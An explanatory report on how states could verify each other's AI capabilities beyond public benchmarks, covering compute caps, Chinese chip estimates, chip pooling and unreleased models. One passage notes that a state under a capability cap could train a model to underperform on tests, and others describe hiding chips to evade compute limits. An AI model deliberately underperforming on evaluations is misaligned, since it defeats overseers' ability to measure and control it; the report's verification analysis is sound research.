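# Verifying the AI capabilities of state-backed programmes beyond public benchmarks

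## Public benchmarks, state-backed programmes and limits on AI

The most accessible evidence of a country's artificial intelligence (AI) capabilities comes from public benchmarks, which are published sets of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI models. The scores cover models that developers release. A government can also fund, direct or classify AI work whose best systems are never released, so the country may be more capable than its scores suggest. This matters most when states consider limiting AI together, because a state that gives up some of its capabilities wants to know what the other side still has.

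*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run, the long computation in which a model learns from data, of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. If both governments took up the draft, American officials could download and test DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and Chinese officials could do the same with gpt-oss-120B, from the American company OpenAI. When the draft appeared, both models were near the frontier, meaning the most capable models existing at a given time. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B, so each side would know that the other had already exceeded the proposed limit. But neither could tell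 from a released model whether the other country had a larger one in a company's laboratory or a military data centre.

Scher and colleagues expect every party to want assurance that the others run no secret project. Distrust starts earlier, when limits are proposed. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Biden, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Chinese officials naturally regard such American proposals as a trap. An agreement on limits also remains hypothetical. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that the two governments have agreed to keep talking and to set up a channel for AI incidents. But President Trump opposes anything that would control or stifle superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

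### What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark is a set of tasks and a way of marking them. The tasks might be mathematics problems with known answers, or faulty programs with tests that a correct repair must pass. The tester connects the model to software, called a harness, that presents each task, supplies any tools the rules allow and collects the answer. Another program, a person or a second model then marks it. The score is usually the share of tasks solved.

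If a model solves 400 of 500 tasks drawn at random from a larger pool, its score of 80 per cent has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points, so a rival that scores 78 per cent may be just as good.

The test set-up can change the score much more. A model that succeeds on 30 per cent of its attempts at each task scores about 30 per cent when it gets one attempt per task. If the tester allows five independent attempts and counts a task as solved when any of them succeeds, the same model's expected score is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. Tools, prompts, computing budget and further training can also raise a score. Testers call the work of getting a model to perform at its best "elicitation", and weak elicitation produces a score below what the model can do.

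Public benchmark scores can also be too high, because the tasks end up in training data and developers can deliberately tune models for them. Held-out tests guard against this by keeping their tasks private. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) applies the same reasoning to checks between states, arguing that a developer who knows a test's detailed content can prepare a system that passes the test but defeats its purpose. He adds that a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, which is another reason to keep it secret.

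A published score measures one model in one set-up on one date, and the date also needs careful interpretation. The research organisation Epoch estimates that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones on average, but it dates each model by its public release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* objects that Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, often hold their strongest models internally for months. If so, the gap between release dates partly reflects how long each company waits to release its models.

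Observers also cannot tell from a benchmark score how a model gained its ability. A developer can reach a score it could not have reached alone through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", from cycling, for everything a follower gains by staying close behind: distilled outputs, cheaper datasets, methods that someone else has already proved, and stolen secrets. This matters to a state considering a limit on AI because a rival that depends on drafting may slow down when the leader does, while a rival with the same scores and its own methods may carry on.

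### Funded, directed and classified programmes

A state-backed programme is AI development that a government funds, directs or runs, including work that private companies do for it. A government has the least control when it only supplies money or computing power and the developer decides what to build. In a directed programme, officials choose the goal and may also choose the staff and the deadline. If a programme is classified, the law bars people working on it from publishing their results or, in some cases, admitting that it exists.

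RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes Chinese state funding for AI, including an $8.2 billion state-led fund for start-ups, subsidised vouchers for computing power, and a national network that pools computing resources across public and private data centres. Some of the support comes closer to directing AI development. Local governments from Shanghai to Shenzhen have set up AI laboratories, and Beijing is paying two companies, Denglin Technology and Moore Threads, to develop substitutes for the software that the American chipmaker Nvidia supplies with its chips.

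The American money in RAND's comparison is private investment of $100 billion to $500 billion in OpenAI's Stargate project. Private funding does not show how closely the American state is involved, since one company can have several different relationships with the state at once. It might train its public model with its own money, build a special version for a defence ministry, and have security-cleared staff develop a third model that it may not mention. Examples of classified work are hard to find in either country because a programme has already lost much of its secrecy once outsiders can name it and cite its model and score. A thin public record is therefore weak evidence that little of this work goes on.

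Most leading Chinese models come from private companies. RAND's eight examples of Chinese general-purpose AI developers and models include four start-ups (DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax), three models from large technology companies (Alibaba's Qwen, Baidu's ERNIE and Tencent's Hunyuan) and only one model from a public institution (WuDao, from the Beijing Academy of AI). RAND also credits private firms with most of the sector's growth and calls some of the state's effort wasteful, including its allocation of AI chips. A high benchmark score for DeepSeek is therefore good evidence of what Chinese engineers can do, but only indirect evidence about a programme run by the Chinese state.

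### Four kinds of limit

Proposals to limit AI restrict different things, and each one would send inspectors after a different fact.

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI models, counted in operations or chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set numerical caps on training compute. Scher and colleagues propose the lowest cap, 10²⁴ operations per training run, with monitoring from 10²². Another proposal would ban runs above 10²⁵, and two would allow runs up to 10²⁷ but also limit how many operations a system may perform each second.

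The thousandfold spread makes a large difference to the hardware needed. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision typical of training, and a large run might use 40 per cent of that. By a rough calculation, a thousand H100s would reach 10²⁴ operations in about a month, while 100,000 of them would take more than nine months to reach 10²⁷. A smaller facility could therefore break a lower cap, and Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored sites.

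Inspectors would have to establish how many operations went into each training run, so they would need to know where the chips are and what they are computing. Benchmark scores hardly help with that. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* explains that chips are a promising target for verification because frontier training needs large numbers of them, governments can detect, count and withhold them, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones.

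Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that better data and algorithms would keep improving models under a compute cap. Researchers use the term "effective compute" for compute multiplied by the gains from better training methods. If methods become twice as efficient, a training run of 10²⁴ operations achieves what 2 × 10²⁴ achieved before. The draft by Scher and colleagues therefore restricts some research as well. Inspectors would then also have to establish what researchers are working on, and the draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers for this.

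**A cap on capability** is meant to limit the danger directly. Finke notes proposals never to develop AI beyond certain levels. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest a conditional version for the United States. It would specify in advance how much automation of AI research would pose severe risks, and give companies that pass that threshold incentives to move resources into safer work. They are unsure whether the benefits would outweigh the downsides.

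An inspector verifying a capability cap needs to know what a state's best system can do under strong elicitation, whether or not the system has been released. Benchmark scores are unreliable evidence of this because a state under a cap wants a low score, unlike a company trying to sell a model. The state can lower its score by submitting a weaker model, making little effort at elicitation, or training the model to underperform. A capability cap therefore depends on measuring the programme's undisclosed capability, which is what its best system can do beyond the published results.

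In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of an interdisciplinary research group propose pausing frontier training worldwide and halting the production of chips that can train frontier models. Factories would make chips suited only to inference, the running of finished models, and the older chips would gradually go out of use. The group thinks such a pause could last a decade or more. Each side would have to confirm that no frontier training was under way and that no factory was making training chips. The group argues that an evader trying to get well past today's frontier would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to convince the world that the chips were being used for something else.

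Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, is less confident about how long a pause can last. In Gan's model, compute keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project reaches the frozen frontier sooner and the other side has less time to respond. One worked example supports cooperation only through month 18.9. That figure depends on the example's assumptions, and it falls short of a decade partly because Gan allows the chip supply to grow, while the research group would cut it off.

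**A slower agreed pace.** *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes slowing the growth of AI capability without halting it. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators with employee-like access to confirm that they have. Companies in democracies would then coordinate limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would seek whatever agreement with authoritarian states they could verify. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

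Measuring the pace of progress takes at least two readings of the best internal system, in the same set-up, some months apart. If each reading is independently uncertain by 2 points, the difference between them is uncertain by about 2.8. Public scores could also create the appearance of a slowdown. ChinaTalk distinguishes restrictions on what goes into development, such as compute, from rules that make companies hold back finished models for longer safety tests. Such rules delay releases, so public progress looks slower for a while, although capability inside the companies may be growing as fast as before.

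### Verification and undeclared work

Verification is how one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on whether states can verify compliance.

Intelligence gathering can supply some of the same facts as verification, but it works differently. An intelligence service looks for anything useful about a rival, works without the rival's consent, and often cannot show its evidence without exposing a source. A verifier answers a narrower question set by the agreement, using at least some methods the parties settled beforehand, so it can present its findings to the accused state and to others. The inspected side can also insist that inspectors learn whether a training run stayed under the cap but nothing about how the model works.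 Both activities use national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, signals interception and other remote sensing, operated without the other side's help. Scher and colleagues allow these, and their draft supports independent checking by Washington and Beijing alongside the coalition's own.

Work is declared if a state reports it to the other parties, and undeclared otherwise. This is separate from whether the work is classified. A government can declare a classified data centre to its treaty partner in confidence without telling its own public, and a private company can hide a cluster of chips that was never classified. When work is declared, inspectors know where to go and have a statement to test. They still have to test it because, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns, self-reporting does not replace outside oversight.

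Inspectors cannot visit undeclared sites if they don't know where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcing a compute limit into three jobs: keeping monitored chips within the rules, steering newly made chips into monitored sites, and finding hidden chips. The eight proposals they compared focus more on the first. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail soonest, because as training methods improve, a smaller facility is enough to break the rules. If that search fails, each government would still be judging the other by what it had chosen to show, even with perfect inspection of every declared site.

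## How state funding and priority raise an AI programme's capability

A secret AI programme would worry a rival government only if state backing could make it strong. States can supply money, chips, electricity, researchers, data and foreign technology. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that these give China much of an advantage. She argues that American observers mistake Beijing's ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful capability. Her objection is strong for most of these resources but weaker for chips, because a government can move the ones it already has from many users to a single developer.

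### Money

A developer has to pay for chips, salaries and failed experiments long before a model earns anything, and a state can cover those costs without expecting a quick return. China's main instrument is the government guidance fund, through which officials invest public money in favoured industries and try to attract private investors. Leia Wang reports in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that these funds had commitments of 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) by the end of 2024. Nearly a quarter of their capital went to AI-related firms between 2000 and 2023. The total includes commitments to infrastructure projects, and actual spending is smaller than the amount committed. But the state now has few competitors as an investor. Foreign investors took part in 54.8 per cent of Chinese venture capital deals by value in 2018 and about 20 per cent in 2023, and in 2024 state-owned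 capital made up 82 per cent of new contributions to venture funds.

Much of this money reaches developers with short deadlines attached. National funds typically invest in regional funds, which invest in smaller funds that private investors usually manage. The national funds have horizons of 15 to 20 years, but local officials change posts every three to five years and want results before they leave. Private investors also want results quickly, and more than 80 per cent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals require the company to buy back the investor's stake if it misses a target, such as a date for listing on the stock market. A developer funded on these terms has good reason to prefer a product it can sell soon over a long research project that may fail.

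Public investors tend to crowd into whatever Beijing favours. By mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models, many of them nearly identical, and Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, called the contest a waste of computing power. In *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, DiPippo, Sine and Lenain (2026) describe corruption and short-termism in the guidance funds and doubt that tighter supervision alone will fix the short-termism. They also find that direct subsidies, tax breaks and government procurement have levelled off or fallen since about 2022. Beijing now relies more on mandates, which firms and other institutions have to pay for themselves.

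The American government spends far less on frontier AI than American companies do. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to link the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data for use in AI. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to spend a little over $53 billion across three years. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle hold 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, so a large American state programme would need hardware that private companies own.

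### Pooling chips

A government can help developers pay for computing power, as China does with vouchers, or it can order other users to give up their chips. Vouchers tend to spread computing power among many small users. If the government instead pools chips for one developer, that developer can train a larger model, run more experiments, or spend longer on the later stages of training.

The value of a pool depends on how fast the frontier is moving. Suppose that effective compute at the frontier grows by a factor of g each year, so that after t months it has grown by a factor of g^(t/12). A programme that suddenly multiplies its compute by k gets the increase that ordinary growth would have brought after t months, where g^(t/12) = k. Solving for t, with ln as the natural logarithm, gives:

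months gained = 12 × ln(k) / ln(g)

Suppose a state gives one developer four times its previous compute, so k = 4. If each year frontier compute grows fivefold and training methods become three times as efficient, then g = 15 and the developer gains 12 × 1.386 / 2.708, or about 6 months. If g is 30, the gain is about 5 months, because the frontier advances faster. All of these inputs are assumptions, and the formula leaves out the time needed to collect the chips and train the model.

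Pooling chips gives the programme a one-time gain. After that, it needs new chips or better methods just to keep pace with the advancing frontier. To gain another 6 months from pooling, it would have to quadruple its compute again, to 16 times the original amount.

The gain also shrinks if the chips work poorly together. In a large training run, thousands of chips each process part of the data and exchange results before the next step, so fast chips wait for slow ones and for the network. Chips from different makers also need different software. If a fourfold pool delivers only 60 per cent of its nominal compute, k falls to 2.4 and the gain to about 4 months.

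Some published estimates fit the formula. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice non-profit, estimates that the US has roughly 16 times as much AI compute as China and cites an estimate that compute alone should leave China about 13 months behind. With k = 16 and g = 15, the formula gives about 12 months. 80,000 Hours also cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that distillation closes about half the gap and is equivalent to having four times as many chips. Under the formula, a fourfold increase closes exactly half of a sixteenfold gap, because 4 × 4 = 16. This agreement is only a check on consistency, since the researchers may have reasoned in the same way.

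Pooling could help the United States too. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute together have less than half of the world's total, so on average each has under 10 per cent. If Washington gave one of them all the compute that the five largest cloud companies own, k would be at least 7, and the gain would be almost 9 months or more at g = 15. The companies would have to shut down most of their cloud services, search and advertising to free the chips, so a full pool is hard to imagine outside an emergency. Chinese officials would probably notice one.

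### How much compute China could pool

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* is the best public attempt to count China's chips. In it, Aqib Zakaria adds up the chips that Chinese users bought legally, smuggled, made domestically or rented abroad. He converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak operations per second by those of an Nvidia H100. This ignores differences in memory and software, which can make a chip much better or worse in practice.

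| Source of chips | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal foreign purchases | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese production | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Remote access abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Zakaria's total for China is about 14 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates exist worldwide. Even if Americans used all the rest, they would have only about six times as much as China. The sixteenfold figure is closer to the ratio of chips that each side openly owns. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's leading AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. The five largest American owners hold about 14 times that share, and other American companies add to the American total.

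Rented chips, the largest item in Zakaria's count, would be the least useful to a secret state programme because they sit in other countries' data centres, where the owner or the local government can cut off access. Zakaria also doubts that Chinese developers can use them for large training runs, because data takes too long to travel. But 80,000 Hours describes how four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in 2025 with training data on hard drives in their suitcases, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it. Distance is therefore less of an obstacle when the whole training run happens at one site. A state that wanted both secrecy and control would still prefer the roughly 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China.

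In the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino also arrives at 2.8 million H100-equivalents by estimating how much compute Chinese AI services and training need. He calculates that running finished models takes 237,000 H100-equivalents working continuously. He divides this by 55 per cent to allow for idle time, adds 128,000 for training, and gets about 558,000. He then assumes that only 20 per cent of all the chips China has bought are in use at any given moment, and divides the 558,000 by that share.

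The agreement between the two articles is weaker evidence than it looks. Corvino's total would be 5.6 million if that last share were 10 per cent and 1.9 million if it were 30 per cent. He may also have counted some idle time twice, because his 558,000 already includes idle chips. His workloads keep about 271,000 chips busy on average over a year, and if those are 20 per cent of the fleet, the total is about 1.4 million.

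Corvino's estimate for training is more useful for judging the effect of pooling. He divides it among five major laboratories, ten smaller ones, five state or military-related developers and some specialised work. If one major laboratory had a fifth of the 128,000, pooling all 128,000 would give k = 5 and a gain of about 7 months at g = 15. The state could also take chips from commercial services, but many of those are poorly suited to training. China's Nvidia H20s, for example, have strong memory but little arithmetic power, so they are better at running finished models.

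#### Smuggled and licensed chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch used two methods. It added up the chips allegedly diverted from legitimate supply chains, nearly 300,000 in total, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It also multiplied the number of sellers in China by the amount each probably sold. The main uncertainty is the share of smuggling that investigators detect, which Epoch puts at between 10 and 80 per cent. Two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the cloud company Megaspeed, account for most of the alleged total. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

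Trade records give some independent evidence of chip smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling, although it can't show who now has the chips.

*Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg report of November 2026 carried by The Straits Times, describes loan documents for a Shanghai data centre. They listed a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips, a server with slightly older Blackwell chips, and 32 servers with H200s, an earlier Nvidia model. Exporters need an American licence to ship Blackwell chips to China, and Bloomberg could not establish how the rack got there. The documents cover only equipment that borrowers offered as security, a tiny fraction of the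 800,000 servers that the developers may eventually install at the site.

In one of these deals, a leasing company wholly owned by a local government agency in Shanghai lent 90 million yuan to the firm that listed the older Blackwell server. Public finance was therefore supporting a business that used restricted American chips. This is not nearly enough to show that Beijing organised the smuggling or that a state-run laboratory was using the servers.

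China's national policy has sometimes limited its AI developers' access to foreign chips. Washington approved sales of the H200 to China in January 2026, but according to 80,000 Hours, Beijing told its AI companies to hold off in order to protect Chinese chipmakers. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Beijing required new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese chips, and that projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them (*US to block Nvidia's sale of scaled-down AI chips to China*, 2025). A developer that accepted state money could therefore have weaker hardware than a private competitor.

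#### The claim that China's compute is 6,000 times larger

The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compares a Chinese government figure of 1,882 exaflops with roughly 0.3 exaflops for the Chinese machines on the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. One exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second. According to the article, the two figures are not directly comparable. Most of the difference comes from what each figure counts.

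The Top500 ranks machines by how fast they solve equations using 64-bit numbers. AI models can use much shorter numbers, which chips process faster. The Star reports that 1,882 exaflops would be between 120 and 230 by the Top500's standard. This leaves a ratio of roughly 400 to 700.

The rest comes mainly from differences in what each list covers. The Chinese ministry reports AI computing capacity across the country, including ordinary commercial data centres. The Top500 includes only individual machines whose owners submit a test result, and its co-founder Jack Dongarra said in 2023 that China had stopped submitting details of its most advanced machines. Some Chinese supercomputers were therefore missing from the ranking, but their absence is not evidence of thousands of hidden AI data centres.

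The ratio also went out of date within months. *China's LineShine tops the TOP500, and it did it without GPUs* (Harold, 2026) reports that LineShine, a state-run supercomputer in Shenzhen, took first place on the TOP500 list in June with 2.198 exaflops, ahead of the US Energy Department's El Capitan at 1.809. This entry alone would cut the 6,000-times ratio to about 750 without adding any AI data centres. LineShine came only fourth on a test closer to AI work, because it has no chips designed for that kind of arithmetic.

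A vice-minister announced China's intelligent computing capacity of 1,882 exaflops at a press conference, and Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) reported it as the figure for the end of March. If the ministry counts operations at a precision typical of AI training, this capacity equals about 1.9 million H100s, which roughly agrees with Zakaria's estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside China.

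#### How much of it the state can direct

Beijing can direct only a small part of this capacity through its national computing network. According to CCPIT, China's trade promotion council, the network's trial platform monitors 1,129 facilities and can assign work to 110 exaflops of computing power. If CCPIT and the ministry measure capacity the same way, that is about 6 per cent of the national total. The government could presumably order companies to hand over more, but it would still have to make the machines work together.

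Waste complicates the calculation. RAND criticises the poor allocation of chips, and Wang reports that many data centres have stood idle or run at 20 to 30 per cent of capacity since the boom of 2023. The state could take over idle chips without interrupting anyone's work, but many would be hard to use for one large training run, especially if they are spread across small sites. Chan's newsletter, High Capacity, also mentions poorly built data centres in the national network.

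A few large clusters would suit a state programme better. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) describes the Dawning 8000, which the Chinese company Sugon exhibited in July as the country's first domestically produced cluster of 100,000 AI processor cards. A cluster built from one family of chips avoids many of the problems of a mixed pool, but the number of cards alone is not enough to judge how well it trains a model.

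### Power and permits

An AI programme cannot start training in a new data centre until the site has electricity. A state can bring that date forward by building power stations, giving the project priority for a grid connection and speeding up its permits. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, finds that speed matters more to data-centre companies than cheap power or tax breaks. It estimates that a year's delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. A company should be willing to pay at least double the usual American price for power if it can start a year sooner.

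The United States has more to gain from government help with building AI clusters. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were on American soil in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment, but permitting rules, political opposition and a shortage of grid capacity increasingly limit new ones. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps it run less efficient chips. Its LineShine supercomputer, for example, draws about 42 megawatts to outperform the American supercomputer El Capitan, and does fewer calculations per watt.

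Qian objects that this electricity advantage matters little while China lacks advanced chips and memory. Industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity, so the national total doesn't show how much is available to AI developers. She and TIME both identify chips as the current constraint. Extra power would become more valuable if China's chip supply grew through looser export controls or its own production.

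### People and data

Good researchers raise capability by choosing better experiments and wasting less compute. High Capacity credits the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory with doing basic research, working on technical standards and training new specialists. RAND's *Will China's Industrial Policy Help It Win the AI Race?* (2025) predicts that state support will help with shortages of talent as well as chips and energy.

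Qian thinks accounts of a Chinese talent advantage rely too much on a few famous researchers who returned from the United States. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese companies pay about an eighth of what leading American laboratories do and offer less compute for experiments. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff.

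These figures show that China struggles to recruit from the United States. A directed programme could instead reassign people who already work in China. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees there, according to 80,000 Hours, and a growing number stay. DeepSeek's size suggests that a small group can build a strong model. The state could bring several such groups together to stop them repeating each other's work. But state control might also make their work worse. DiPippo and colleagues warn that political control of investment and companies may lead to poorer economic decisions.

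States hold data that private developers cannot easily get, such as health records, surveillance video and the results of military tests. Qian doubts that such data helps China train better general models. Chinese developers and their foreign competitors train models mostly on the same public internet, only about 1.1 per cent of which is in Chinese. Much of China's material is inside apps that block outsiders, and the apps' owners have little incentive to share it.

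Developers also use a growing share of their compute for later training, which relies more on specialised tasks and feedback than on raw text. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that this share was about 5 per cent at OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2024 and is projected to reach 55 per cent by late 2026. Chinese laboratories still buy much of their specialised data.

Her argument is weaker for narrow government uses. Years of surveillance video could improve a system that tracks people, and test records could improve one that designs weapons, even if neither helped a general chatbot. Public benchmarks would seldom detect such gains. The Genesis Mission gives the American government a similar opportunity with the Energy Department's scientific data.

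### Foreign technology

A state can help its developers acquire foreign technology by financing purchases, ignoring smuggling or paying domestic companies to reproduce what they cannot buy. Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal in China, as Epoch points out, so smugglers can find customers there fairly openly.

China's larger effort is to replace foreign chips. The national semiconductor fund, known as the Big Fund, has raised 138.7 billion, 204 billion and 344 billion yuan in three rounds since 2014. Chan compares the whole effort to the Manhattan Project. Nvidia held at least 90 per cent of China's AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese-designed chips made up 41 per cent of it in 2025. Gul (2026) reports in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the food-delivery company Meituan trained a strong model, LongCat 2.0, entirely on Chinese chips.

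Chip production remains the bottleneck. Chinese factories cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, so they repeat steps on older machines, which raises costs and spoils more chips. Fast memory is also scarce. According to 80,000 Hours, Huawei could use Chinese-made memory in only about 16 per cent of its AI chips in 2026, and the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. Chan reports that a Shenzhen laboratory has a prototype of the most advanced kind of lithography machine, but he thinks commercial use is probably years away.

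Distillation is quicker than building a chip industry. Anthropic says Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude models in three months. Chan considers such campaigns serious, but says that distillation improves models only up to a point and that Chinese researchers have made real advances of their own.

### State laboratories and private developers

State laboratories do not lead in public AI development, as RAND's list showed, which suggests that state backing does not reliably produce the best AI. Several leading private developers have unlikely origins. Gul notes that DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund. Z.ai, also called Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University, a public institution, but now operates as a company. State-run organisations have done better with supercomputers such as LineShine, where the goal was clear and the state was the customer.

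This record supports Qian's warning against treating national resources as AI capability. It is weaker evidence of what a determined government could do, because Beijing has mostly taken a different approach. DiPippo and colleagues find that it reserves heavy and security-sensitive industries for state-owned companies and leaves AI to private ones. It steers those private companies through incentives and political supervision. Chan adds that Chinese policymakers are more interested in spreading AI through the economy than in building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. China has never publicly tried to put its best chips and researchers into one frontier project.

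Such a project could start from an existing model. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so a military laboratory can copy a leading Chinese model and train it further. With four times the compute of the best private developer, the project might gain 6 months, as in the earlier example, or about 4 if the chips worked poorly together. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's public models lag by about six and a half months. A well-run pool could therefore bring China close to the American public frontier, but it would have to keep adding chips to stay there, and unreleased American models might still be ahead.

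## Why a state's best system may be missing from public results

For six weeks in early 2026, Anthropic's staff used a stronger model than any the company had announced. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, Claude Mythos Preview, dates the first internal use of an early version to 24 February, and the company published the card on 7 April. Anyone comparing countries by public scores in March would have thought an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, was Anthropic's best.

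Anthropic, a private company, itself disclosed the model. A state-backed programme may have more reasons to hold a system back, and the system may never be announced. But concealment forgoes the investment and prestige that published results bring, and a capability cannot deter a rival that does not know about it.

### Classified work and delayed releases

Classification can hide a whole model, or just what officials do with a commercial one. The United States clearly does the latter. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that Anthropic claimed in June 2024 to be the first company with frontier models on classified American networks. By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems. A commercial model's public score is a fair guide to what officials have if they install it unchanged on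 a closed network, but a poor one if they train it further on secret data or give it tools that public testers lack.

Secrecy helps the agency that uses a model, because rivals cannot prepare for a method they don't know about. Others in the same government may prefer to talk. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing in June 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours, citing the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), an official later confirmed that the model had found weaknesses, while the NSA declined to comment. A remark like Warner's suggests strong capability but cannot be compared with a benchmark score.

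A model may be missing from public results because it has not been released yet, even if no law requires secrecy. Developers run safety tests before a release, and officials may want to see the model first. In early June 2026, President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary government vetting of the most advanced systems for up to a month before release. During that time, Washington would know what a new model could do before Beijing did. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, a speaker who briefs governments describes wanting officials to know what is coming so they are ready.

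By waiting, the developer can also use the model for its own research while competitors have nothing to distil. But it loses sales in the meantime, and a company that needs new investors can't wait long. Chinese companies have usually released quickly. When Moonshot launched its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, it planned to publish the weights about a week later. But in August another Chinese company, Z.ai, postponed the open release of its GLM-5.3 weights on safety grounds. ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly giving that reason.

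### Models for selected users

Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available, largely because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work only. It also published many benchmark scores, so it gained the prestige of a strong result without a general release, but outsiders could not check most of the scores.

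In June Anthropic released its next model in two forms. Anthropic describes Fable 5 as the version for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 is the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, for a small number of trusted partners. The general public therefore got a model of Mythos Preview's class, with some abilities blocked, a little over three months after Anthropic first used Mythos Preview internally. The delay was six weeks if an observer accepts a company's own scores as public evidence, and three months otherwise. Both figures start from an early version, so they slightly overstate the age of the finished model.

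Benchmarks of the public version may reveal little about the capabilities its safeguards block. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* covers a later pair of twin models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. They score almost the same on a test of scientific research, at 74.6 and 75.3 per cent. Mythos 5.2 scores 76.3 and 89.6 per cent on two cybersecurity tests, but Anthropic gives no Fable 5.2 scores for them. An outsider who ran those tests on Fable 5.2 would partly be measuring its safeguards.

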